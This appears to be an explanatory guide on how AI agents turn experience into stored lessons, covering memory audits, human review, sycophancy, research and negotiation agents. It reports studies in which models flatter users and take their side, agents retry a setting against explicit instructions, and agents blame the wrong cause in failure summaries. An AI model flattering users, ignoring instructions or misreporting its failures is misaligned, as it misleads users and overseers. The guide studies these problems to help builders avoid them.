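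An audit log helps when a bad lesson gets into memory anyway. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the log shows which agent and session a memory came from, and developers can return to an earlier version or remove content from the history. Returning to an earlier version doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email or losing a sale.

The bad lesson may also have shaped other lessons. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which removing harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

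Deleting everything derived from a removed record can also remove a lot of good material. In another experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, researchers deleted 1% of the turns in long conversations, along with every note that depended on them. This erased 73.0% of the notes when the model had written them from whole sessions, compared with 3.8% when it had written them from four turns at a time. A lesson drawn from a few named episodes is therefore much easier to withdraw without losing others.

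### How reviewers go wrong

People tend to accept a computer's suggestions even when they have information against them, which researchers call *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort, and people who viewed AI more favorably also corrected fewer. Experts show this bias too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI system.

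A one-click approval button is a poor design because it makes accepting a lesson faster than rejecting or rewriting it. Long queues probably make this problem worse. Nguyen and colleagues note that a busy agent could produce thousands of memory changes a day, and haven't tested whether reviewers can maintain their speed on memory stores of more than 200 entries.

Careful reviewers also disagree. The two people who examined the 133 coding lessons gave the same label to 78 of them (58.6%), when chance alone would have produced about 48% agreement. Most disagreements were about whether to reject a suspicious lesson or review it further, and the two never agreed that a lesson was safe, so they agreed more often on what to keep out than on the exact label. But a builder who relied on just one of them would have had a noticeably different queue.

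A reviewer may also be confident without valid expertise, as many experienced stockbrokers are. Approval from such a person can be worse than none, because it makes a guess look like a settled fact.

Some software could automate these errors. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard for agent memory, includes an optional feature that learns which kinds of change a reviewer always approves and then allows them automatically. If the reviewer approves everything because the text sounds plausible, the software will learn to skip the review. Builders should base automatic approval on how approved lessons later performed, not on how often someone clicked "approve".

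### Getting more from each review

Neither Qi and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested the following safeguards, but each one targets an error that reviewers are known to make.

The review screen should show the lesson beside the relevant part of the episode, the evidence against the lesson, and a list of what nobody observed. A reviewer who sees only a well-written lesson can judge little except whether it sounds right. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which agents' notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had, which a reviewer can't catch without the user's own words. The review request in *memorywire* contains the proposed change and, optionally, the reason for it, so the builder would have to add the episode.

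The program can describe the situation and ask the reviewer to predict what will happen before showing them the agent's lesson. It might ask, "If we open 15% above target, how likely is this dealer to make a counteroffer within three days?" Answering first keeps the agent's wording from influencing the reviewer. The program can later score each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the dealer made a counteroffer in that time and 0 if not. If dealers do so 80% of the time, someone who always answers "80%" will average 0.16. A reviewer who does no better over many forecasts can't tell which dealers are more likely to make a counteroffer. When a lesson's own result will never arrive, the builder can at least choose a reviewer with a good record on similar questions.

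**A second person should review some approved lessons.** Suppose people approve 60 lessons a week. A second reviewer can examine six of them, chosen at random, in half an hour without seeing the first decision. If the second reviewer rejects 9 of the 60 lessons examined over ten weeks, the estimated share of doubtful approvals is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 27%. This check finds careless approvals but not mistaken beliefs that both reviewers share.

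The builder can measure leniency directly by adding some lessons known to be wrong to the queue, while making sure the agent never receives them. If a reviewer approves 8 out of 20, the estimated leniency is 40%, although the true figure could be from about 19% to 64%. In the earlier example, where leniency was 20%, asking the reviewer made sense only if the harm was no more than about $10,300. At 40% leniency, that limit would fall to about $5,200.

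## Lessons from writing and advice

When an agent writes for a client or advises a user, that person is often its only reviewer, and they react long before anyone knows whether the memo led to a good decision or the advice worked. An early reaction can confirm some lessons about writing, such as where a client wants a memo's conclusion, but very few about advice, because the user can't yet tell whether it will help.

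### Ratings of prose by a model

A builder who wants feedback before the client reads a draft can ask a model to rate it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) tested whether models recognize expert prose. The researchers took high-quality research papers, removed one section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol served as both writers and judges. Judges who compared the two versions directly preferred the model's text in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. When judges instead scored each version against a checklist that a model had written for that section, the model's text scored higher every time.

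The checklists tended to consist of the paper's claims and results, so a section that restated the whole paper scored well, while the human writer lost points for leaving things out. An agent that learned from such scores might store the lesson "mention every result", and later scores would seem to confirm it.

The experiment counts the published section as the better one. Some of the models' versions may have been better, so the judges may have been wrong less often than these figures suggest.

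Li, Jin and colleagues then had a model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing checklists, so that the experts' sections would score higher than a model's. On five held-out papers, the model's sections scored an average of 4.2 points higher before the revisions, and the experts' sections scored 2.8 points higher afterward. The gap between human papers and GPT-5.6's text was 1.39 points for the best-written papers and only 0.37 for the worst, which suggests that the checklists at least partly measure quality and don't just detect human style.

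A builder can test a writing lesson in a similar way by comparing the agent's drafts with the memos the client finally sent, which take the place of the experts' sections. If "put the conclusion first" is right for this client, the sent versions should follow it more often than the drafts did, including in memos that the lesson didn't come from.

A simple program can check some narrow features of prose without a judge. When the researchers trained a model to continue stories using only checklist scores, its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the human originals averaged 17. Adding a reward computed by a short program brought the average down to 20, but the judge gave both trained models the same score. A program can also count how many words a client cut from a memo, or check whether the client kept the first paragraph.

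### Choices between two drafts

A model's judgment is more useful when it compares two drafts by the same model. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write better stories with only a frozen copy of itself as the judge:

1. The model writes eight stories for the same prompt.
2. The frozen copy compares every pair on one criterion, such as the clarity of the plot. A story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats.
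3. Every 100 training steps, the system adds a new criterion. The newest one counts for half the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half.

Three professional annotators then compared 500 pairs of stories each, shown in no fixed order, and preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Using comparisons in training seems to have been essential to this result. In an automatic test judged by GPT-5.2, the trained model beat the original 73.9% of the time, but only 55.7% when the researchers replaced the comparisons with absolute scores.

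Comparisons added much less on health questions, where the model's score improved by 14.6% with them and 13.4% without. Motwani and colleagues explain that the health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to check one answer at a time.

These results are compatible with the bias toward models' prose, because that bias probably favors neither draft when the same model wrote both. An agent can therefore reasonably compare two of its own drafts and send the better one. But the builder learns nothing from that choice about what a particular client wants.

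The 70.5% also measures how much the model improved, not how often a single comparison was right. Eight stories give 28 comparisons for each criterion, and training continued for more than 1,000 steps, so many random errors could cancel out. If an agent stores a lesson based on one comparison, there are no other comparisons to offset an error.

During training on a single criterion, scores on that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. An agent can overdo a sound lesson in the same way. If it learns that a client likes short memos, it may keep cutting until it removes the reasons behind a recommendation. A trial of that lesson should check the whole memo as well as its length.

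The order of the drafts can also affect which one a model prefers. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Writing-Zero* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, gave the higher score to whichever text came first about 60% of the time. They showed it 1,000 pairs in both orders and kept only the 500 on which it agreed with the known preference both times. Builders usually won't know which draft is better, but they can still discard any comparison whose result changes when the drafts swap places.

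The agent can instead let the client choose, for example by sending two openings for the same memo, one with the conclusion and one without. The openings should differ only in that respect, because otherwise the agent can't tell which difference mattered to the client. Few clients will want to do this often, so it is best kept for preferences that affect a lot of work.

### What a client's edits show

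Edits come from the right person, concern real work, and take no extra effort from the client. They are therefore the best of the three signals for proposing a lesson, provided the agent can tell which edits are corrections.

Learning from people's finished work can take a lot of preparation, as it did for Echo, a code-completion system that learned from programmers' finished code. Dong and colleagues marked the code just before and after each suggestion so they could find what the programmer eventually left between the marks. Programmers often went on to write much more in the same place, so a second model trimmed the result to what they had needed at the time of the suggestion. Another check removed faulty code and unclear cases. The researchers also kept some examples in which it was right to suggest nothing.

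The main training used 50,000 of these examples. The gain also appeared among users outside the company, who accepted 37.6% of the trained model's suggestions, compared with 25.0% of the earlier model's.

A memo-writing agent needs to sort edits in much the same way. If the client adds a paragraph about a contract signed that morning, they are giving the agent new information, not correcting its style. If they leave a paragraph unchanged, they may like it or may not have read it closely.

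Even a real correction doesn't show why someone made it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer's final code may be a temporary compromise, and they leave creative and subjective work to future research. A client may likewise have rearranged a memo to satisfy a colleague or meet a deadline.

### The client's memo, from edit to stored lesson

The client moved the last paragraph of the 4 March memo to the top, and the agent proposed the lesson "this client wants the conclusion first".

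The feedback is accurate but rare. The client sends one memo a quarter, so a trial of ten would take two and a half years. The agent can learn something sooner from its records. If the client left the conclusion at the end of the last six memos, something particular to this memo may have prompted the change.

The agent's own grade has almost no role here, because the lesson is about what this client wants.

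The lesson is worth storing provisionally, because a mistake would do little harm and the agent would see the correction. The agent should limit the lesson to this client's quarterly memos and record the reason for the edit as not observed.

The agent can ask the client when it sends the next draft, instead of waiting for more edits: "Would you like the conclusion at the start or the end of these memos? Should I do the same in letters and longer reports?" The first question names both options because a busy client may agree with whatever the agent proposes. With the second, the agent learns in the same reply whether the preference also applies to letters and reports.

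The client may also state a condition that the agent would have taken years to learn from the edits. For example, they may want the conclusion first only when the memo is a request for money.

If the client says "at the start", that confirms the preference, so the builder can promote the lesson at once for the documents the client named. The agent should save the client's words and the date with the lesson. If the client later moves a conclusion back to the end, the agent should ask again. If someone else starts receiving the memos, the lesson should go back on trial, because the new reader may want something different.

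### Liking advice and being helped by it

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with users or flatter them too much. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

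The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which they had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. On seven-point scales, people whose side the model took felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. An agent that learned from those reactions would learn to take the user's side.

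This experiment compared agreement with opposition, so it doesn't show how people would rate balanced advice. It also measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, not what they did later.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that relied on user feedback. Cheng and colleagues mention the public backlash over the model being "overly sycophantic". A lesson store could drift the same way for one user at a time, and no public backlash would alert the builder.

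Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in real use. They looked for conversations with Claude that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which risked severely distorting a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

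The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was different when the conversation contained signs that harm had already happened:

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
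|---|---|
| A risk of false beliefs, replaced judgments or actions against the user's values | Above average |
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the model drafted | Well below average |

Some users in the last group returned to say that the message "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Most users who had adopted false beliefs kept them. Approval therefore fell when people recognized the harm, but many never recognized it.

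These ratings come from users who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, so the study can't show that risky advice causes approval. It still gives builders good reason not to treat a thumbs-up as evidence that advice worked.

Return visits are no better as a measure. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports interviews in which about half of the people who used AI for help with their relationships said it had little or no effect on them, but most of them still wanted to keep using it. People who found it helpful tended to use it less over time, partly because they had learned to communicate well on their own. An agent that counted return visits as successes could therefore favor less helpful advice.

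Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to any lesson. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a model on five consecutive days. One version of the model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third received neither. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the model seemed more than personal information did. If users' ratings rise in the month after an agent stores a lesson, they might have risen anyway, so the builder still has to withhold the lesson from some users at random to tell whether it helped.

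### Following people up after they act

Few studies check what happened after people took an AI system's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports one that did, a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Some participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and 75% of them later reported following its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* gives the figure as 60% for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations. The researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and again about two weeks later, when people who had received advice were no better off than people who had chatted casually.

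The advice may still have been useful, since a good decision about a job may not make someone happier within two weeks. GPT-4o is also far behind current models. But a builder who saw that three-quarters of users followed the advice might easily have concluded that it helped them.

Expert ratings are also inconclusive. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit. This is compatible with the trial's result, because the experts judged how the advice read, while the trial measured how people felt after receiving it.

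When follow-up is impossible, a builder can sometimes calculate what would happen if people followed the agent's advice. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research of this kind by Taha Choukhmane. Following the AI's advice would bring people closer to the saving, spending and investing patterns that are optimal in standard economic models, although the AI adjusted spending poorly after a change in income. This method works only where a good model of the consequences exists, as it does for retirement saving but not for how a particular employer will react to a request for more money.

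### The job-offer lesson

A user followed the agent's advice to ask for more money and came back pleased. The agent proposed the lesson "tell people to negotiate a job offer before accepting".

The user's thanks are weak feedback, because the user may have received a raise or may just be glad that the conversation with the employer is over. The agent can at least ask what the first offer was, what the user requested and what the employer finally agreed to. The answers would give the agent a useful record, but they wouldn't show what the employer would have offered if the user had said nothing.

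Having the model grade its own work would add no evidence about the outcome, because the grade would be based only on what the user wrote. If the user's message is grateful, the model will probably mark the episode as a success.

The builder should not store this as a general rule, because it would add little to a current model's knowledge, and someone it doesn't suit could lose a job by following it. The agent can keep the record and, if the user confirms it, a note that this user is comfortable negotiating.

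More messages of thanks wouldn't change that decision, because users decide whether to report back and those with bad news may be less likely to do so. Suppose that 120 users follow the advice. Half of those who end up better off return to say so, but only one in ten of those who end up worse off do. The table compares two possible success rates:

| | Advice usually works | Advice works less often |
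|---|---|---|
| Users who end up better off | 100 | 80 |
| Users who end up worse off | 20 | 40 |
| Good reports the agent receives | 50 | 40 |
| Bad reports the agent receives | 2 | 4 |
| **Success rate the agent sees** | **96%** | **91%** |
| **True success rate** | **83%** | **67%** |

The number of people harmed doubles, but the success rate the agent sees drops by only five points. Collecting ten times as many voluntary reports would make both figures more precise, but they would still be misleading.

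To test the lesson properly, someone who runs an agent with many users could adapt the design of Luettgau and colleagues:

1. When a user mentions a written job offer, the agent asks whether it may contact them later about the result.
2. Among those who agree, a random draw decides whether the agent sees the lesson when it writes its advice. Either way, the agent still warns users about any risk it can identify.
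3. The program contacts everyone in both groups after the same interval, such as six weeks, whether or not they took the advice or used the agent again.
4. It asks for facts: whether they requested more, how the employer responded, what pay they ended up with and whether they have the job.
5. The builder compares the two groups as the draw assigned them, then checks whether the conclusion would survive if the people who didn't reply had done badly.

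The random draw can't remove every selection problem, because people who agree to a follow-up may be more confident than those who refuse. The result therefore applies most directly to people who would agree.

Withdrawn offers need separate attention because they are probably rare but very harmful. If *n* people negotiate and none loses the offer, the true withdrawal rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or 3% for 100 people. A user with a second offer might accept that risk, while someone who has been out of work for a year might not. So even a successful trial would support only a lesson with conditions, such as "when the user has a written offer and could manage without it, suggest asking for more".

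An agent that advises a few dozen people a year will never have enough users for this trial. Its builder could instead ask a recruiter to approve each rule, since recruiters see both failed and successful negotiations. The approval should cover only the occupations and countries the recruiter knows, and it should expire on a fixed date. If no recruiter is available, the agent should base its advice on each user's circumstances and not store a rule.

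## Lessons from research and negotiation

Research and negotiation give an agent some quick feedback. An experiment produces a score, and a negotiation ends with a price or without a deal. But the score doesn't show whether the question was worth asking, and the price doesn't show what the other side would have accepted. The agent can therefore draw a wrong lesson that fits everything it saw.

### What a research agent can check soon

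A research agent can rerun an experiment, check whether a cited paper supports a claim, or have another agent repeat the work from its description. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models do the part of research that has such quick feedback. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The tested model designs each experiment and interprets the result, while a fixed second model writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip used to train AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the tasks under the same conditions and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

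They score a model by its compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed for the same result.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the expert's computing time. Current agents can learn a lot from experiments with a clear score.

Models do worse when they have to work out for themselves what counts as success. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, that drop could be chance, and the experts still had the scores. In almost every run with hidden scoring, the models built their own tests. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly made its tests from its own training data, and these often predicted the real score poorly. A lesson based on such a test may hold only for that test.

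Chance is another source of bad lessons. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that determines the random parts of a run). A builder can require a few repeats before the agent writes a lesson about what worked.

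TasteVal gives each model its research problem, so it doesn't measure whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

### How ratings of ideas change after the work

When people don't know how good an idea is, they usually rely on expert opinion. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well that opinion predicts the outcome. They took research ideas about language models, 19 from human experts and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and randomly assigned each to a researcher. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out an idea and writing a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the core method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers from 1 to 10. Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ratings other experts had given the ideas alone.

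| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, but the final difference could be due to chance. Reviewers often assumed before the work was done that a method would succeed, but afterward they could see weak results, missing comparisons and heavy use of computing.

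Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and all the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, so the study reveals little about the ideas of current agents. Its finding about the raters is more useful. The correlation between an idea's overall rating before and after it was carried out was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With so few ideas, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.3 and 0.6, but the early ratings did not clearly predict which projects would turn out well. Even the later ratings measure only the quality of a finished paper, not whether its question mattered in the long run.

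Newer work trains models to predict later outcomes. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model to pick the more cited paper from each pair. *ReviewGuard* (2026) looked at 1,000 highly cited papers and found a correlation of 0.18 between human reviewers' ratings and later citations, compared with 0.43 for its trained model. But citations measure attention as well as value, and they take years to accumulate.

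Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a faster measure in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* They asked models for research ideas and checked whether later papers pursued them. Small Qwen2.5 models beat GPT-4.1, but their forecasts were also broader, which made them easier to match. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) avoids some of this vagueness by training models on 11,488 pairs of ideas to predict which idea in each pair scored higher on a public benchmark.

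Such forecasts can help an agent decide what to try first. They are weaker grounds for storing a lesson that a line of research is worthless, because the models that produce them are trained mostly on ideas that somebody pursued and published. The training data also lacks feedback on abandoned ideas.

### How a lesson to stop prevents its own test

*EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a research system that records both promising and failed directions. Before any experiment, the system ranks ideas by novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity, and it draws the promising directions from the top three. It records a direction as failed if it can't produce working code within a set budget, or if a model classifies the method as failed based on the results. A programming problem can therefore lead the system to record a good direction as failed, and because of the hot stove effect,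 later agents may never find out that it would have worked with better code.

A small calculation shows what "this line of ideas is not worth pursuing" leaves out. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a line of ideas can work and, if it can, each independent variation has a 20% chance of succeeding. After four failures, the chance that the line can work is

0.3 × 0.8⁴ / (0.3 × 0.8⁴ + 0.7) = 15%.

If a success would be worth 20 days of work, a fifth variation is worth 15% × 20% × 20 = 0.6 days on average. That justifies an attempt that takes half a day, but not one that takes a full day. So the agent can be right to stop now and still have no basis for a permanent rule. A stored rule would keep the estimate at 15% and include no reminder to reconsider when attempts take less time.

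The four failures may also be weaker evidence than they seem. If all four variations relied on the same faulty assumption, they count as one failure, and the line still has a 26% chance of working. A variation that changes the assumption is then worth about one day, so it would be reasonable to try it immediately.

The cost of an attempt is falling quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' compute multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Claude Opus 5.5's attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. A failed attempt may therefore be weak evidence of what an agent could achieve six months later.

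Agents can also make the opposite mistake and keep retrying something that has failed. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that repeated a training setting at least six times, although it had been told in its instructions that the setting failed and not to try it again. Agents justified such repeats by claiming that "this time the context is different". In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents retried puzzles in which they had reached a dead end. None of the 126 retries succeeded, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end. In all 24 of their summaries, the agents blamed problems such as a click that hadn't registered and failed to identify the real cause.

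A useful record therefore has to include the reason an attempt failed. *PACE: Research Proving Agent for Adaptive Conjecture Exploration* (2026), which describes a system for proving theorems, recommends recording the exact step that failed, the assumptions that applied there and why it failed. A later agent can then distinguish a gap in one proof from a counterexample to the theorem.

Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, tested a structured version of such records. A separate agent examines the code and logs after a failed attempt and fills in a short form. It must choose from fixed lists to state:

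- whether the implementation, the method, the hypothesis or the measurement failed;
- whether the failure is local, limited to certain conditions or general;
- whether the result contradicts the idea or is merely partial, unstable or inconclusive;
- whether to retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the route.

Before its next experiment, the research agent must accept or reject each record and give a reason. On a set of scientific programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 31.6% on its first attempt and 31.6% on a plain retry. It solved 36.8% with one record from a failed attempt, and 47.4% with one record summarizing three failed attempts. It solved 44.7% when shown the raw code and error messages from each attempt over three rounds. These percentages are consistent with a set of 38 tasks, which would mean that the summary record led to only one more solved task than the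 raw code and error messages.

Wang also tested stored records on three new problems about wave behavior. Agents solved none without records, one with records of successes, and all three with records of failures. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that negative results can help an agent try something different rather than just stop.

### The research lesson, from a failed week to a dated record

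After four variations of one approach failed in a week, the research agent proposed the lesson "this line of ideas is not worth pursuing".

The agent should first repeat the best variation with several seeds, to check that noise didn't hide an improvement. A program should attach the scores and logs. A separate agent should use them to identify the likely cause, because the agent that did the work may blame the wrong thing.

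The builder should refuse the proposed lesson and keep a dated record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and model | 2–6 March, with the exact model version |
| What the agent tried | Four variations on one dataset, with links to the code and logs |
| Result | None beat the existing method by more than the variation between repeated runs |
| Shared assumption | The labels in the dataset are accurate |
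| Type of failure | Method, on this dataset; inconclusive for the approach as a whole |
| Not observed | Results on other data, or without the shared assumption |
| Reopen if | Someone corrects the labels, or a new attempt costs less than half a day |
| Next review | 1 September |

This record supports one narrow lesson, which is that the agent shouldn't try another variation that relies on the existing labels when working on this dataset. The agent can use this lesson provisionally, and a small test of a fifth such variation could prove it wrong.

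The conditions for reopening have to be facts that a program or another agent can check. A condition like "reopen if circumstances change" would let the agent repeat the same experiment whenever it found an excuse. The review date also matters, because a condition may come true without anyone noticing.

If the research team says "no more this quarter", the agent should store that as a preference with an end date. The expert ratings in Si and colleagues' study give little reason to treat a senior researcher's dislike of an untested idea as proof that it can't work.

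A builder with many closed lines can also set aside time to test a random sample of them. If 20 such tests all fail, probably fewer than 14% of the closed lines would have passed. If three of the 20 succeed, the agent is giving up too easily. Testing only the most promising-looking lines would bias this estimate.

### What a closed deal hides

A negotiating agent faces a different gap in its feedback. It sees the final price but not the other side's *reservation price*, the worst price that side would have accepted. Suppose that an agent buys a machine for 100 when its target was 105 and its owner would have paid up to 110. The deal looks good, but its quality depends on the seller's limit:

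| | Flexible seller | Firm seller |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price the seller would have accepted | 90 | 99 |
| Price paid | 100 | 100 |
| Total gain available to both sides | 20 | 11 |
| Buyer's gain | 10 | 10 |
| **Buyer's share of the gain** | **50%** | **91%** |

The agent's records would be the same in both cases. With the flexible seller, it paid 5 less than its target but 10 more than necessary. If it stores "this opening offer works well", it may keep overpaying and count every purchase below 105 as further support. The target is only a number that someone chose, so beating it isn't evidence that the tactic was good.

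In a simulated negotiation, the researcher sets both sides' limits and can calculate each side's share of the gain. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over how many units a buyer would order and how much it would pay. The three leading models they tested, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, each reached a deal every time they negotiated with a copy of themselves. An agent that counted closed deals as successes would have seen no difference between the three, although the buyer's share of the gain was 38% with GPT-5.2, 54% with Gemini 3 Pro and 91% with Qwen3-Max.

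The simulation also showed which contracts would lose money on average for one side. The weakest group of models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, while the leading models never did. A real buyer might not notice the loss until sales came in low months later, and even then could blame bad luck rather than the contract.

How much each side stood to lose from delay strongly affected how they split the gain. Buyers got an average of 40% when they stood to lose more than the seller, and 71% when the seller stood to lose more. Who made the first offer changed the buyer's share by only about one percentage point. In real negotiations, an agent rarely knows how much of a hurry the other side is in, so a selling agent can easily attribute a result to its opening price when the buyer's deadline caused it.

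Failed deals can also provide information that closed deals don't. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1 negotiate a job package under a time limit. The agents closed 4% of deals when they knew only the total time allowed, and 32% when they also saw the time remaining at each turn. The average value of the closed deals was almost identical in both conditions, so anyone who compared only those deals would have missed the effect.

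### Judging a deal by its later effects

A deal may not produce the promised benefit. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries negotiating tariffs and shares of each other's trade. They negotiate once a year, and the effects appear over the following quarters. After five years, an economic index from 0 to 100 combines growth, unemployment, inflation, trade balance and progress toward trade targets.

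Negotiations in the simulation can fail in two ways. In a *superficial agreement trap*, the countries agree in conversation but never make a valid commitment, or make one and never deliver on it. In an *execution-binding failure*, the signed terms are valid but achieve little, for example because the exporter can't produce enough goods. In one case, broad promises about access to machinery reduced the unmet share of an export target only from 24% to 21%, while a narrower deal with specific terms reduced it to 10%.

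Kong and colleagues also built an agent, TACTIC, that learns from these delayed results:

1. It saves each proposal with the other country, the terms, whether both sides signed and what happened afterward.
2. A fixed formula scores the outcome by whether the terms took effect, how far they reduced the unmet target and how they affected the economy.
3. Fixed rules update a profile of each opponent's reliability, predictability and willingness to concede.
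4. The language model compares its plan with the results, names any failure and writes a short lesson.
5. Before the next talks, the program finds past deals with the same partner and product, and ranks them by outcome score.

This design keeps the model from grading its own deals. The scores can still be misleading, because several deals and outside events affect the economy at once.

All the language-model agents in the experiment used GPT-4o-mini, now a very old model:

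| Agent | Talks ending in agreement | Final economic index |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model without memory | 75% | 57.1 |
| Language model with memory of the current run | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the agreement rate is a poor guide to value. Their examples support this for individual deals, but the five agents rank in the same order on both measures.

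TACTIC was tested for learning in three runs of 20 consecutive episodes, all against the same opponent. Its index rose from 58.2 in the first three episodes to 73.2 in the last three. A version that carried nothing from one episode to the next also improved, from 58.4 to 65.2. That improvement can't come from stored lessons, so the best estimate of their benefit is the final gap of 8.0 points, not the full 15-point increase.

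The researchers then added TACTIC's parts one at a time:

| Parts in use | Final economic index |
|---|---|
| None | 51.6 |
| Memory of past deals | 55.3 |
| Memory and opponent profiles | 59.0 |
| Memory, profiles and planning | 63.9 |
| All of these and written reflection | 68.8 |

Each addition helped, although the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the researchers made the additions. They designed both the simulation and the agent, and they acknowledge that the two may suit each other unusually well.

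For a seller of used equipment, the practical lesson is to record a sale when the money arrives, not when the buyer says yes.

### Do lessons from simulated opponents transfer?

A builder might let a negotiating agent practice against copies of itself, where mistakes do no harm. Liang and Xu's results show how misleading such practice can be. The table gives the buyer's average share of the gain for each pairing of their three leading models.

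| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini 3 Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 61% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max looks like a very strong buyer when it negotiates with itself, largely because it is a weak seller. Its share as a buyer drops by 30 points or more against the other two models. Liang and Xu conclude that results from self-play "do not transfer directly" to other opponents, and recommend testing the exact pairing of models before using it.

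These models had no stored lessons, so the experiment shows how much results depend on the opponent, but not whether a particular written lesson transfers. Kong and colleagues trained TACTIC against one fixed opponent and left transfer to other negotiation settings for future work. Neither study involved human opponents.

A lesson from simulation should therefore be stored as a candidate with no successful real trials. The builder can first test it against several models, and discard or narrow it if it works against only one. Simulation is more reliable for finding mistakes that don't depend on the opponent, such as accepting a price below the owner's limit. A program can check for these mistakes in every real deal.

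### The opening-price lesson, from one sale to a fair test

After one good sale, the selling agent proposed the lesson "opening 15% above target gets a better price".

The agent's own grade adds no evidence for the lesson, because the agent can only compare the price with the target. The lesson is still worth testing, since the agent will make more sales and can vary its opening offer. For now, the agent should apply the lesson only to the kind of dealer involved in this sale, and should not rely on it when selling machines for which losing a buyer would be expensive.

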